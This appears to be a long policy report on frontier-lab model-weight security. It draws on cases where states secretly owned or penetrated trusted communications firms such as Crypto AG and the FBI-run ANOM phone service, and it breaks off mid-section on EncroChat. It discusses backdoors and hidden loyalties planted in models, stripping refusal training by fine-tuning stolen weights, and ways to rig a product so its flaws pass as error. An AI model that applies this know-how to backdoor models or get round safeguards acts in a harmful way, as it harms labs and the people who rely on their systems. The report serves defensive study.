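# What secret state control of trusted communications companies implies for the security of frontier AI model weights

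## Model weights, trusted vendors and the scale used to rate lab security

Intelligence and police agencies have secretly owned, run or broken into companies that people relied on to keep their communications private. The CIA and German intelligence, for example, secretly owned the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, now hold model weights, files that a state could want as badly as private communications. Because the labs are young and there is little public evidence about state operations against them, the history of communications companies is useful for learning how states gain such access, how long it stays hidden and what ends it.

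### What weights are

A large language model is a file of numbers called weights. A program turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and uses the result to pick the next piece of text. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. The weights stay fixed after training, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. For a frontier model, the file runs to terabytes (thousands of gigabytes).

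A frontier model's weights cost a great deal to produce and little to use. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent for running a model on a thousand tokens (pieces of words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

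Most customers use a frontier model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the developer's servers and get text back. The developer can screen those requests, keep logs and close accounts, but none of these safeguards apply to a copied weight file. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, such as training to refuse help with building weapons. Anyone who holds a copy can weaken these by fine-tuning, which is a little further training on chosen examples. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a stolen weight file as an immediate capability, which the thief can run and adapt without doing any research. The developer cannot recall a copy. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had already leaked permanently, and cited press reports about Meta in 2023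 and the French developer Mistral in 2024.

### Where a lab keeps them

Weights rarely exist as a single copy. A training cluster saves partially trained versions, called checkpoints, to disk. Inference servers, the machines that answer users, need the finished weights in memory. Researchers load them to fine-tune or study the model, the lab's own staff use the model internally, and some customers run it on their own premises. These are the five environments that RAND set out to protect. Forgotten checkpoints, backups and researchers' copies that were meant to be temporary create more copies, sometimes without the security team's knowledge.

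The security of model weights depends as much on the people with access as on the machines. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) as work that needs direct access to weights. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have this access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also heard that some people in operations, legal or law-enforcement roles hold emergency access to all the relevant encryption keys, which bypasses most other defences.

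Cloud providers also handle weights on a lab's behalf, using their own hardware and staff. OpenAI, in a statement in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, named Microsoft as its technology partner and said that it offers outsiders its most capable models by API so that the weights remain under control. An API keeps the weights away from customers, but it does not protect them from the people who run the servers.

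### Copying, watching and altering

A state attacker is an intelligence, military or police agency, or a group working for one. It may want to copy the weights, monitor the lab's systems or alter the model, and each aim requires a different kind of access.

Copying the weights requires exfiltration, which means moving data out without permission. The weights are very large, but the attacker needs to succeed only once and can then leave. Watching takes longer and moves far less data, such as staff messages, research code and customers' conversations. Some of the most valuable material is tiny. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a new training technique, and that such a technique can improve every later model a rival builds, whereas stolen weights yield one model. But the rival needs the chips and engineers to use the technique.

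An attacker who wants to alter a model has to change its training data, code or weights, but may never need to take anything out of the lab. The change could create a backdoor (a deliberate hidden weakness that gives access to those who know of it) or a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or state).

RAND's 2024 framework covers the theft of model weights and considers manipulation of the model only as a step towards stealing them. Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect the integrity and availability of a lab's critical assets as well as their secrecy. From 1 January 2027, an Illinois law will require large developers to guard weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to the lawyer Lisa Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

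The distinction affects how much the communications cases can show. The agencies mostly wanted to read other people's messages, so the cases are most relevant to watching. They are also relevant to altering, because the agencies weakened Crypto AG's product in order to read what its users sent. They are less useful for judging whether someone could steal terabytes of data unnoticed.

### Why a trusted vendor attracts attackers

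A trusted vendor is a company whose customers rely on it to keep information secret and do not, and usually cannot, check its product themselves. A foreign ministry that buys a cipher machine sees readable text go in and gibberish come out, even if the cipher is deliberately weak. A firm that installs a software update can use the digital signature to verify who signed it, but not whether someone tampered with the code before it was signed.

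One compromised supplier can give an attacker access to all of its customers, even those with excellent defences, and RAND has collected examples. The CIA and German intelligence owned Crypto AG, which gave them access to classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. The SolarWinds breach was a supply-chain compromise, an attack through a supplier, component or update that the target trusts. It affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and many US government departments, including the Pentagon. Attackers don't need to be states to use this method. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$, which included teenagers, gained access to 366 companies through Okta, a firm that manages logins for other firms. The group got into Okta through one of Okta's own vendors.

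A frontier lab is both a customer in this sense and a vendor. It buys chips, cloud computing, and chat and video software, and it builds on open-source code. An attacker can reach the lab through any of these. The lab's customers send it documents, source code and private questions, but they cannot inspect the model they are using.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's report is the usual reference point for discussing how well a lab protects its weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, industry experts and senior staff of frontier AI companies, and searched published accounts of real attacks. They identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. They included a vector if there was evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched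 for uses that had never become public.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the maker |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A backdoor in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the security system altogether | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
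| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation: training a new model on the outputs of the target |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planted USB sticks; at the extreme, military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment or software the lab uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing staff or placing a job candidate |

The categories overlap somewhat. RAND lists Crypto AG under both backdoors and supply chain attacks. The table also shows that ordinary hacking plays only a small part. A lab with flawless software could still lose its weights through a bribed engineer, and RAND stresses that spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another.

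RAND sorted attackers into five classes by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and had experts score how feasible each attack vector is for each class. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class. The budgets in the table are for a single operation.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
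| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

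Budgets alone understate the threat from the two highest classes, OC4 and OC5. These attackers also have legal cover, the power to intercept communications networks and, in OC5, access that a state has built up over decades. The most capable countries can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so an attack of that class is not unusual. Insiders, who use legitimate access for their own ends or on someone else's behalf, have far fewer resources than a crime syndicate but much more access. RAND puts both in OC3 because a robust defence against either takes similar investment. An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service is harder to defend against, because the service adds its own resources to the employee's access.

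SL3 is meant to protect against criminals and lone insiders, and SL4 is the first level meant to protect against governments. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* story in which people familiar with security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic put both companies at or just below SL3.

A lab at SL3 reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights, and lets authorised users work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4 the lab no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware where security depends on it, so physical devices must enforce the critical limits, such as how fast data can leave. RAND raises the number of independent security layers from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a modest set of overlapping defences may be enough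 against an attacker who holds two zero-days (previously unknown flaws), but an attacker who holds fifty can defeat those defences one after another.

SL5 also keeps weights that are not in production use on a network with no connection to the outside world, and allows hardware and software only from the lab itself or an extremely reliable source. Systems at the four lower levels can "likely" stop their attackers, while SL5 is defined more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

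RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Their views on the upper levels ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Experts therefore still dispute whether an SL4 rating proves that a lab is safe against states.

The framework also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. RAND warns that labs will find protection significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. The framework is even less suited to covert ownership, because an agency that secretly controls a company through its owners of record can set the company's security policy. SL4 includes vetting investors, but most of the measures depend on management wanting to keep the attacker out.

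### What has followed since 2024

In July 2026, RAND extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same five attacker classes and identified 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights. They also introduced separate insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). They call the 2024 levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, though the older labels remain common.

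The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together lab security staff, government specialists and data-centre operators, is working towards a specification for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues published its preliminary draft, version 0.1, in March 2026. They wrote it as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, and concentrated on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The goal is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

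The draft also assumes a different kind of lab than RAND did. RAND assumed that a frontier model must be available online to customers, which limits how far anyone can isolate it. Thiergart and colleagues consider a lab close to automating AI research, where more of a model's value comes from work inside the company, and they propose a network with no external connections. They leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Nevo, proposes a national programme to reach that level.

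### How the cases were chosen

In the sections that follow, a case qualifies only if official documents, court records or authenticated leaks show that a state or police agency took part. Suspicion alone is not enough, however widespread or technically well founded.

One important case, Dual_EC_DRBG, is less well established than Crypto AG. It is a method for generating the random numbers on which encryption keys depend, and anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. The US standards agency NIST recommended it until 2014. RAND states the secret ownership of Crypto AG as fact, but on Dual_EC_DRBG it writes only that reports allege a backdoor by the US National Security Agency (NSA). This report includes the case because many vendors could adopt the same standard at once, but it treats deliberate sabotage as an allegation.

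SolarWinds passes the test on weaker evidence than Crypto AG. The US government, a victim of the attack, has officially blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, but unlike with Crypto AG, no comparable record from the attacker's side is public. The evidence is weaker still for GEA-1, an early cipher for mobile data. RAND calls its flaw a suspected backdoor, and suspicion alone does not count as evidence here.

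The test can detect only operations that came to light, a bias that better documents would not remove. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The number of documented cases is therefore a minimum, and those cases may well be the clumsier or unluckier ones.

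## Crypto AG, a cipher company secretly owned by the CIA

Crypto AG, based near Zug in Switzerland, made machines that governments used to encrypt messages to their embassies, armies and spies. In 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company together. The CIA became the sole owner in 1994 and kept the company until 2018. The agencies called the operation Thesaurus and later Rubicon. It is unusually well documented because someone leaked the agencies' own histories of it.

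The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF made the story public in February 2020. The Post's article, *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* (Miller, 2020), draws on a 96-page history that the CIA's in-house historians completed in 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. The Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* (Reuvers and Simons, 2020) is a longer account based on the CIA history and further papers by German officers. Paul Reuvers and Marc Simons also advised the reporters on technical questions.

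Both accounts therefore rest largely on what the agencies that ran the operation wrote about it. US and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. But Miller warns that they present the operation as a triumph and mostly leave out harder questions, such as what the United States knew about assassinations and ethnic cleansing by governments that used the machines. The two accounts also differ on some dates and sums.

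### From a handshake to a purchase

Crypto AG's founder, Boris Hagelin, was a Russian-born Swede who made a fortune in the Second World War from the M-209, a portable cipher machine. An American typewriter factory built about 140,000 of them for US troops. In the early 1950s he developed a stronger machine, the CX-52, which defeated the methods American codebreakers had used on his earlier models. Most countries used Hagelin's equipment, so US officials feared they would no longer be able to read most of the world's secret messages.

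William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker of his day, had been friends with Hagelin since the 1930s. According to Miller, the two men shook hands on a secret deal over dinner at a Washington club in 1951. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved, and older, weaker ones to the rest. In return, he would receive up to $700,000 for lost sales.

The details of this first agreement are less certain than what followed. The Crypto Museum reports that US officials rejected Friedman's proposals in 1950 and 1951, and that Hagelin acted as though they had accepted. The National Security Archive (2020), a US research centre that has published many of Friedman's papers, points instead to an offer Friedman took to Zug in 1955. The same papers suggest that the parties weakened the CX-52 in practice by giving different groups of customers different instruction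 manuals, some of which described a less secure way of using the same machine.

The arrangement depended on Hagelin's goodwill, which was fading by 1957. Unsold machines were piling up, and that year he covertly sold 347 CX machines to countries on the American blacklist. In November 1960 the CIA put the deal in writing as a licensing agreement. Miller gives the payment as $855,000 plus $70,000 a year, and the Crypto Museum gives it as $600,000 plus $75,000 a year. The CIA also paid towards marketing, so that Crypto AG would win contracts over rivals the agency could not influence.

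Until then, the agencies had mainly controlled who could buy strong machines, but electronics gave them control of the design. Hagelin had done most of the mechanical design himself, and his engineers had almost no experience with circuits, so the company accepted help from the NSA, which designed the inner workings of the company's first electronic model, the H-460. Miller dates the launch to 1967. According to the Crypto Museum, the NSA delivered its design in 1965, but the company didn't announce the machine until 1970. The company then repaired it until 1972 because the Italian army had returned its first 82 units as faulty. By either account, the NSA was designing Crypto AG's products before any agency owned a share of the company.

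By then Hagelin was in his seventies, and the CIA worried that he might die or sell to someone else. In 1967 French intelligence offered to buy the company jointly with the Germans, and Hagelin told the CIA. Two years later the Germans took a proposal to Washington, and the CIA agreed to join if the French stayed out. The CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG in June 1970, in equal shares. Miller puts the price at about $5.75 million. The Crypto Museum gives 25 million Swiss francs, which it converts to about $7 million. At the exchange rate of the time, a little over four francs to the dollar, 25 million francs matches Miller's figure.

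### How the owners stayed hidden

The agencies could build their cover on an existing ownership structure. Around 1950 Hagelin had placed the company under a chain of Liechtenstein entities to reduce his taxes, with the help of a local law firm, Marxer and Goop. The company was owned through bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates, so no public register named the owner. Anyone who looked into Crypto AG after 1970 found what still looked like a rich man's tax arrangement.

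The BND then added intermediaries, each of which knew only the next. According to the Crypto Museum's reconstruction, the law firm thought it was dealing with a German trust company, and the trust company thought the owner was the office that managed the West German state's property. That office passed the ownership papers to the BND, which gave half the shares to the CIA under a separate memorandum unknown to the trust company. The lawyers may have guessed that something was odd. The BND history, which Miller quotes, describes their annual fee as "less for the extensive work but more for their silence and acceptance".

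The German electronics company Siemens provided Crypto AG with an advisory board and technical help, and had agreed to pose as its owner if anyone pressed the question of who owned it. The arrangement gave suspicious employees a plausible explanation for the outsiders who kept interfering with their designs.

Sture Nyberg, who ran the company from day to day, was the only member of the new board who knew of the CIA's involvement. CIA and BND officers settled policy at their own meetings, and the chief executive carried it out. Nyberg's successor, Heinz Wagner, came from Siemens and received technical training at the NSA before he took over in 1976. The company had more than 250 employees by then, and nearly all of them believed they were making and selling secure machines.

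The main advantage of covert ownership over recruiting an employee or breaking in is that an intelligence agency doesn't have to hide from the company's managers. Crypto AG's managers worked for the CIA, so engineers who found a weakness reported it to executives who already knew about it and could order them to leave it alone.

### How the machines were rigged

An electronic cipher machine of this kind used a secret key to generate a long stream of characters that looked random, and combined the stream with the message. The recipient's machine had the same key, so it could generate the same stream and remove it. The message was safe as long as nobody else could predict the stream.

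Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a designer could build a circuit whose output looked endlessly random but repeated soon enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. He first tried a version of the idea on the mechanical CX-52. His modification made the machine run longer before repeating, but its new motion followed a pattern that he could attack. Crypto AG advertised the modified machine as more secure, and customers ordered it in large numbers.

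The rigged machines did not normally transmit their keys, although the Crypto Museum knows of one voice encryptor that did. The NSA still had to intercept the messages and do the computing needed to decrypt them. But the rigging made decryption far quicker, at times cutting it from months to seconds.

Crypto AG made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else. The owners argued constantly over who counted as friendly. They had originally agreed that NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland could buy secure machines, but the NSA kept removing countries from that list, including Spain, Greece, Italy, Turkey, Portugal and Belgium. The BND objected to spying on its allies.

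As customers and employees learned more about cryptography, the designers had to hide the weaknesses better. According to the BND history, the rules they adopted around 1980 required a rigged algorithm to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if someone found the flaw, "easily masked as implementation or human errors". Someone who took a machine apart could therefore prove that it was weak, but not that anyone had weakened it on purpose. The same difficulty applies to hidden changes in AI models.

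### What the operation yielded

Miller counts more than 120 customer countries, including Iran, Saudi Arabia, Argentina, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring say in *Operation Rubicon* that the company sold to over sixty. They may be counting different things, since the Crypto Museum found 62 countries and the United Nations named as targets in the documents, and it thinks the true list is longer.

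At times, including in the 1980s, Crypto AG's machines accounted for about 40% of the diplomatic cables and other foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The agencies also estimated how much they would have been able to read without the company:

| Traffic | Share the NSA could read | Estimate without Crypto AG |
|---|---|---|
| All enciphered messages it intercepted, 1977 | About 57% | 29% or less |
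| Messages from the rigged electronic machines, around 1980 | 96% | About 7%, the rate for new machines from the independent rival Gretag |
| Iranian messages, 1980s | 80 to 90% | Below 10% |

These figures come from the agencies themselves, and outsiders cannot check them without the intercepted messages. Kornbluh (2020) called on the CIA and the NSA to release the history and the files behind it in *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years*.

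In 1978 the NSA monitored the Egyptian president's messages home during the Camp David peace talks. During the Tehran hostage crisis, which began in 1979, President Carter often asked how Iran's leaders were reacting to the latest exchange. Bobby Ray Inman, who then ran the NSA, told Miller that he could answer about 85% of the time, because Iran and the Algerian go-betweens both used Crypto AG machines.

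Even the famous cases are not always well established. According to the CIA history, the United States gave Britain intelligence from Argentina's Crypto AG machines during the 1982 Falklands War. The Crypto Museum reports that the NSA refused to help, and that the Dutch navy showed the British how to break the machines instead. The CIA's historians had an obvious interest in the version that credits the United States.

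Crypto AG's customers also paid for the operation. Sales rose from 15 million francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, and the two agencies split the profits and spent them on other operations.

### Why the Soviet Union and China never bought

The Soviet Union and China correctly suspected that Crypto AG had ties to the West, and they could avoid its machines because they did not need to buy cipher equipment abroad. The Soviet Union replaced all its systems in 1948, and the CIA's historians describe the Soviet, Chinese and North Korean ciphers of the early 1950s as almost impenetrable. Eastern European countries used Soviet equipment, so Crypto AG began to see them as a market only after the Soviet bloc collapsed.

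The most exposed governments were those that needed strong encryption and could not make their own. Some later became less exposed, including Iraq, which largely stopped buying from Crypto AG in the 1980s, when Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production. The Soviet Union and China avoided the company's products, but the United States still learned a good deal about both countries from what other governments wrote about dealing with them.

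### Why exposure kept failing to end it

Evidence against the company began to surface in the 1970s. Friedman had left his papers to a library in Virginia, including years of correspondence with Hagelin. The writer James Bamford found the letters while researching his 1982 book on the NSA, *The Puzzle Palace*. The US government reclassified them, arguing that the library had released them in error, and the American Library Association challenged this in court and lost. In the same year a CIA officer, introduced to visitors as a historian, went through Hagelin's own files with his permission and sent the incriminating ones to CIA headquarters. The letters that did become public could not have revealed the purchase, because Friedman died in 1969, before it took place.

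Peter Frutiger, Crypto AG's head of research and development, repaired weak machines for customers who complained. In 1977 the NSA found that it could no longer read Syria's messages and traced the problem to him. Wagner fired him after the agency complained. The CIA and the NSA were furious about the firing because they thought a dismissed employee was more dangerous than one on the payroll. Frutiger gave a different account in a 2020 interview, saying that he had knowingly cooperated with the agencies and left because of his conscience.

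In 1977 the company's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned it and had ordered the weaknesses. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (GPDel) later found the police file, and its report *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) describes what happened to the complaint. The army's signals office did not obtain a suspect machine, which a neighbouring country had been using, until 1982. It found that the circuits did not match the user manual, but in 1983 it concluded that it could neither prove nor refute deliberate tampering. It then concentrated on checking the machines Switzerland used.

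After Frutiger left, other employees still found weaknesses in the company's ciphers. In 1978 Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and her colleague Jürg Spörndli found that an attacker who knew just 100 characters of a message could break one of the company's main products. Caflisch also designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it could not break. Managers stopped production after 50 machines had been built with it, and the company sold those to banks, which were not targets. Wagner told a few researchers that the firm "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean pressure from the German government and stopped pressing the issue.

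The agencies decided they needed an expert whom the engineers would respect. In 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, who became the company's scientific adviser. Every six weeks he met NSA and German codebreakers to agree on new rigged designs, which he then presented to the engineers as his own. He also dealt with customers who had doubts.

Several governments found weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines on their own. Italy and Egypt had complained about the H-460 by 1976, and Argentina's navy discovered the flaw in the newer machines in June 1979. The company usually responded with an improved version that removed the weakness the customer had found but still let the NSA read the messages with more computing power. Argentina accepted its repair, but its navy mainly wanted to read its neighbours' messages, so it asked the company not to tell them about the flaw.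 When Argentina concluded after the Falklands War that its machines had exposed its messages, Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated voice scrambler, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

US officials were careless too. In April 1986 a bomb killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman at a Berlin disco. President Reagan announced that Libya's embassy in East Berlin had received orders beforehand and reported success afterwards, which revealed that the United States was reading Libya's messages. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto AG machines. Its officials questioned Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, that year but took no further action until 1992.

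In March 1992 Iran arrested Bühler, who knew nothing about the rigging, and held him for nine months. Miller presents the arrest as a delayed response to Iran's suspicions. The Crypto Museum notes that the charges covered spying, bribery and alcohol but not faulty machines. It adds that the CIA came to think Iran wanted someone to trade for an Iranian held in Switzerland. The BND secretly supplied the $1 million that the company paid for Bühler's release, and the CIA contributed nothing.

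Bühler came home suspicious, lost his job and went to the press. He appeared on Swiss television in March 1994, and the federal police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company that year. Only two of them could describe any tampering. The police traced the company's ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital, and closed the case in 1995 without identifying the owners. At least half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia, cancelled or suspended their contracts. Iran, which had arrested Bühler, started buying again almost immediately.

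Reporters got much of the story right during the next few years. In December 1995 The Baltimore Sun described minutes of a 1975 meeting that listed an NSA mathematician among the people advising on a new machine. Der Spiegel published its own report in 1996. In 1998 CovertAction Quarterly alleged that the United States had read the messages of 120 countries through Crypto AG. The blog Intel Today reproduces the passage in *CRYPTO AG — "MINERVA A History"* (2020). The company's chief executive dismissed the 1995 story as invention by disgruntled former staff. In 2000 his successor cited the Liechtenstein holding company as proof that no outsider could influence the firm. When the leaked histories appeared in 2020, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that the rigging had long been known and only the documents were new.

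Many governments kept buying from Crypto AG because nobody could prove who owned it and every flaw had an innocent explanation. Replacing cipher machines across a whole foreign service is also expensive, and many governments, especially poorer ones, never did it. Changing supplier did not necessarily help. German intelligence sources told the Crypto Museum that Western agencies tried to gain influence over every company that made encryption equipment, and that they spread damaging stories about Gretag, which refused. Egypt eventually turned to an Austrian firm, Mils Electronic, but the leaked papers indicate that the BND controlled this firm too, though the extent of that control is unclear.

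The intelligence services that discovered the secret had no reason to make it public. Britain received the resulting intelligence from the Americans, and Sweden had known the secret from early on. The blog post *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) describes an alliance called Maximator, in which Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France exchanged details of the weakened algorithms so that each could read the messages too.

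### The German exit and the sale

The Bühler affair led the BND to leave its partnership with the CIA. By 1993 the Cold War was over, the company was losing money, and German leaders feared a scandal if their European allies learned that Germany had helped spy on them. The CIA bought the BND's half for about $17 million and received the shares in June 1994. According to the CIA, it went on sharing the intelligence afterward, but according to a BND officer, the Americans changed some of the algorithms so that the Germans could no longer read the messages.

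Crypto AG was already in decline. Strong encryption was becoming available as ordinary software, and by the mid-1990s the company would have gone bankrupt without US government money. It remained useful mainly because customers kept their old machines. In 2018 the owners sold what was left for an estimated $50 million to $70 million. One buyer was CyOne, a company formed through a management buyout, which now serves only the Swiss government. The other, the Swedish entrepreneur Andreas Linde, took over the brand and the international business.

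Linde told Miller that he had heard the allegations but considered them rumours. The company's government customers had reassured him, because he assumed they had tested the machines thoroughly. Each customer may well have assumed the same about the others. The GPDel later found that the Swiss economics ministry had decided to suspend his company's general export licences after a cabinet meeting in December 2019, before the story broke, apparently to avoid bad press. In July 2020 the company announced that it would lay off 83 of its 85 staff.

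The CIA had sold the company before the reporters published, and falling demand for cipher machines did more to end the operation than any exposure. The 2018 sale date is less certain than the earlier dates because the leaked CIA history essentially stops in the mid-1990s, and Miller relies on current and former officials for the end of the operation.

### The Swiss inquiry and Omnisec

The GPDel opened its inquiry two days after the first reports and published its findings on 10 November 2020. It questioned 32 current and former federal officials and obtained intelligence files from a converted army bunker. It confirmed that the CIA history was authentic, though it found the parts about Switzerland often imprecise and sometimes wrong.

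The delegation found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The service did not try to stop this. It collected technical details so that it could read the same messages, and in the 2000s it did so with American consent. When the federal police investigated the Bühler affair, the service told them it had no sign that foreign intelligence was behind the company. The delegation concluded that the service had no authority to put its own access ahead of a criminal investigation without asking the government.

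Only the head of the service and one or two others in it knew at any time, and they did not tell the defence ministers they worked for. In 2017 the director of the successor agency refused to accept a written note on the subject. No minister heard of it until August 2019, when journalists were already investigating. The delegation judged the cooperation legal but held the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what Crypto AG had done.

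The Crypto AG machines that Switzerland itself used were sound, according to every check the delegation learned of. The delegation partly credited Swiss experts, who could examine and even influence a domestic supplier's designs, and it advised the government not to buy encryption from abroad.

But a domestic supplier was not always safe. The delegation also found that another Swiss manufacturer, which it did not name, had sold insecure devices to the federal government and two large companies. SecurityWeek reported that SRF identified the manufacturer later that month as Omnisec, which had split off from Gretag in 1987. The buyers included the Swiss intelligence services and UBS, the country's largest bank. The authorities noticed the problem only in the mid-2000s, according to Swissinfo's *Second Swiss firm allegedly sold encrypted spying devices*, and it is unclear whether they warned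 UBS. Omnisec's last chief executive responded that its customers had always valued security and discretion.

The evidence that the CIA controlled Omnisec is weaker than the evidence for Crypto AG. The Crypto Museum lists Omnisec as CIA property based on unpublished documents. Miller's sources told him that the CIA secretly bought a second encryption company after the Germans left and propped up a third, but he names neither.

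## Encrypted phone companies run or penetrated by police

Police forces have used similar methods against criminals. Several small companies have sold modified smartphones that exchange encrypted messages with other phones on the same service. Many of their customers were drug traffickers and other organised criminals. Because they risked prison if police read their messages, they had stronger reasons than most buyers to check what they were using. Police still gained access to at least four such services. The FBI secretly ran ANOM, and European and Australian police penetrated EncroChat, Sky ECC and Ghost without their operators' knowledge.

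Prosecutors wanted to use the messages as evidence, so the police eventually had to disclose the operations. This makes them easier to date than intelligence agencies' operations, although many technical details remain secret.

### ANOM, a company run by the FBI

Phantom Secure, a company based in Canada, sold encrypted phones until the FBI seized its platform in 2018. Its chief executive pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy and was sentenced to nine years in prison. The closure forced many criminals to look for another supplier. The FBI offered ANOM as a replacement, with substantial help from the Australian Federal Police, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, in *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*.

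An informant who was already developing a new encrypted phone service agreed to work with the FBI, according to a radio report published by WFAE (2021). The informant offered the phones to trusted distributors, who sold them quietly to criminal groups, so the FBI did not have to invent the product or find its first customers. The US price was about $1,700 for six months, according to Courthouse News. The distributors described the service as "designed by criminals for criminals" and did not know that the FBI was running it.

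*AN0M in the High Court* (Balani, 2026) explains that when a user pressed send, the app created a second message containing a copy of the first and some extra data about it. This second message went to a server that the police could access. US prosecutors compare this to email's blind carbon copy function. The police could therefore read the messages without breaking any encryption, whereas Crypto AG's owners still had to intercept and decrypt its customers' messages.

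According to American University's *Operation Trojan Shield*, the FBI placed the server in a third country to avoid accidentally collecting domestic messages, which US law sets stricter rules for intercepting. The third country stored the copies and regularly passed them to the FBI under a cooperation agreement.

Police also helped ANOM by closing its competitors. Demand for ANOM rose after European investigators announced the end of EncroChat in July 2020, and much faster after police closed Sky ECC in March 2021. In a press release reproduced by ccinfo.nl, Europol calls Sky ECC customers' move to ANOM a "deliberate and strategic" part of the operation.

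While ANOM was running, the FBI used its messages to deal with more than 150 threats to people's lives, and customers kept using their phones. The bureau shut the service down in June 2021 on a date it chose, not because customers had discovered the operation. Police made more than 500 arrests in two days, and US prosecutors charged 17 alleged distributors. *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty to Racketeering*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, reports that all eight of those extradited by then had admitted taking part in the conspiracy.

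### EncroChat, Sky ECC and Ghost, penetrated from outside

Investigators became interested in EncroChat in 2017, after police kept finding its phones during operations against organised crime, as OCCRP reported in *Encrochat Encrypted Phone Service Busts Result in 6.5K Arrests, €900M Seized* (2023). The company kept servers at a commercial data centre in Roubaix, in northern France, according to Computer Weekly's *European Court of Justice ruling on EncroChat*. This gave French courts jurisdiction over part of its system, even though most of its customers lived elsewhere.

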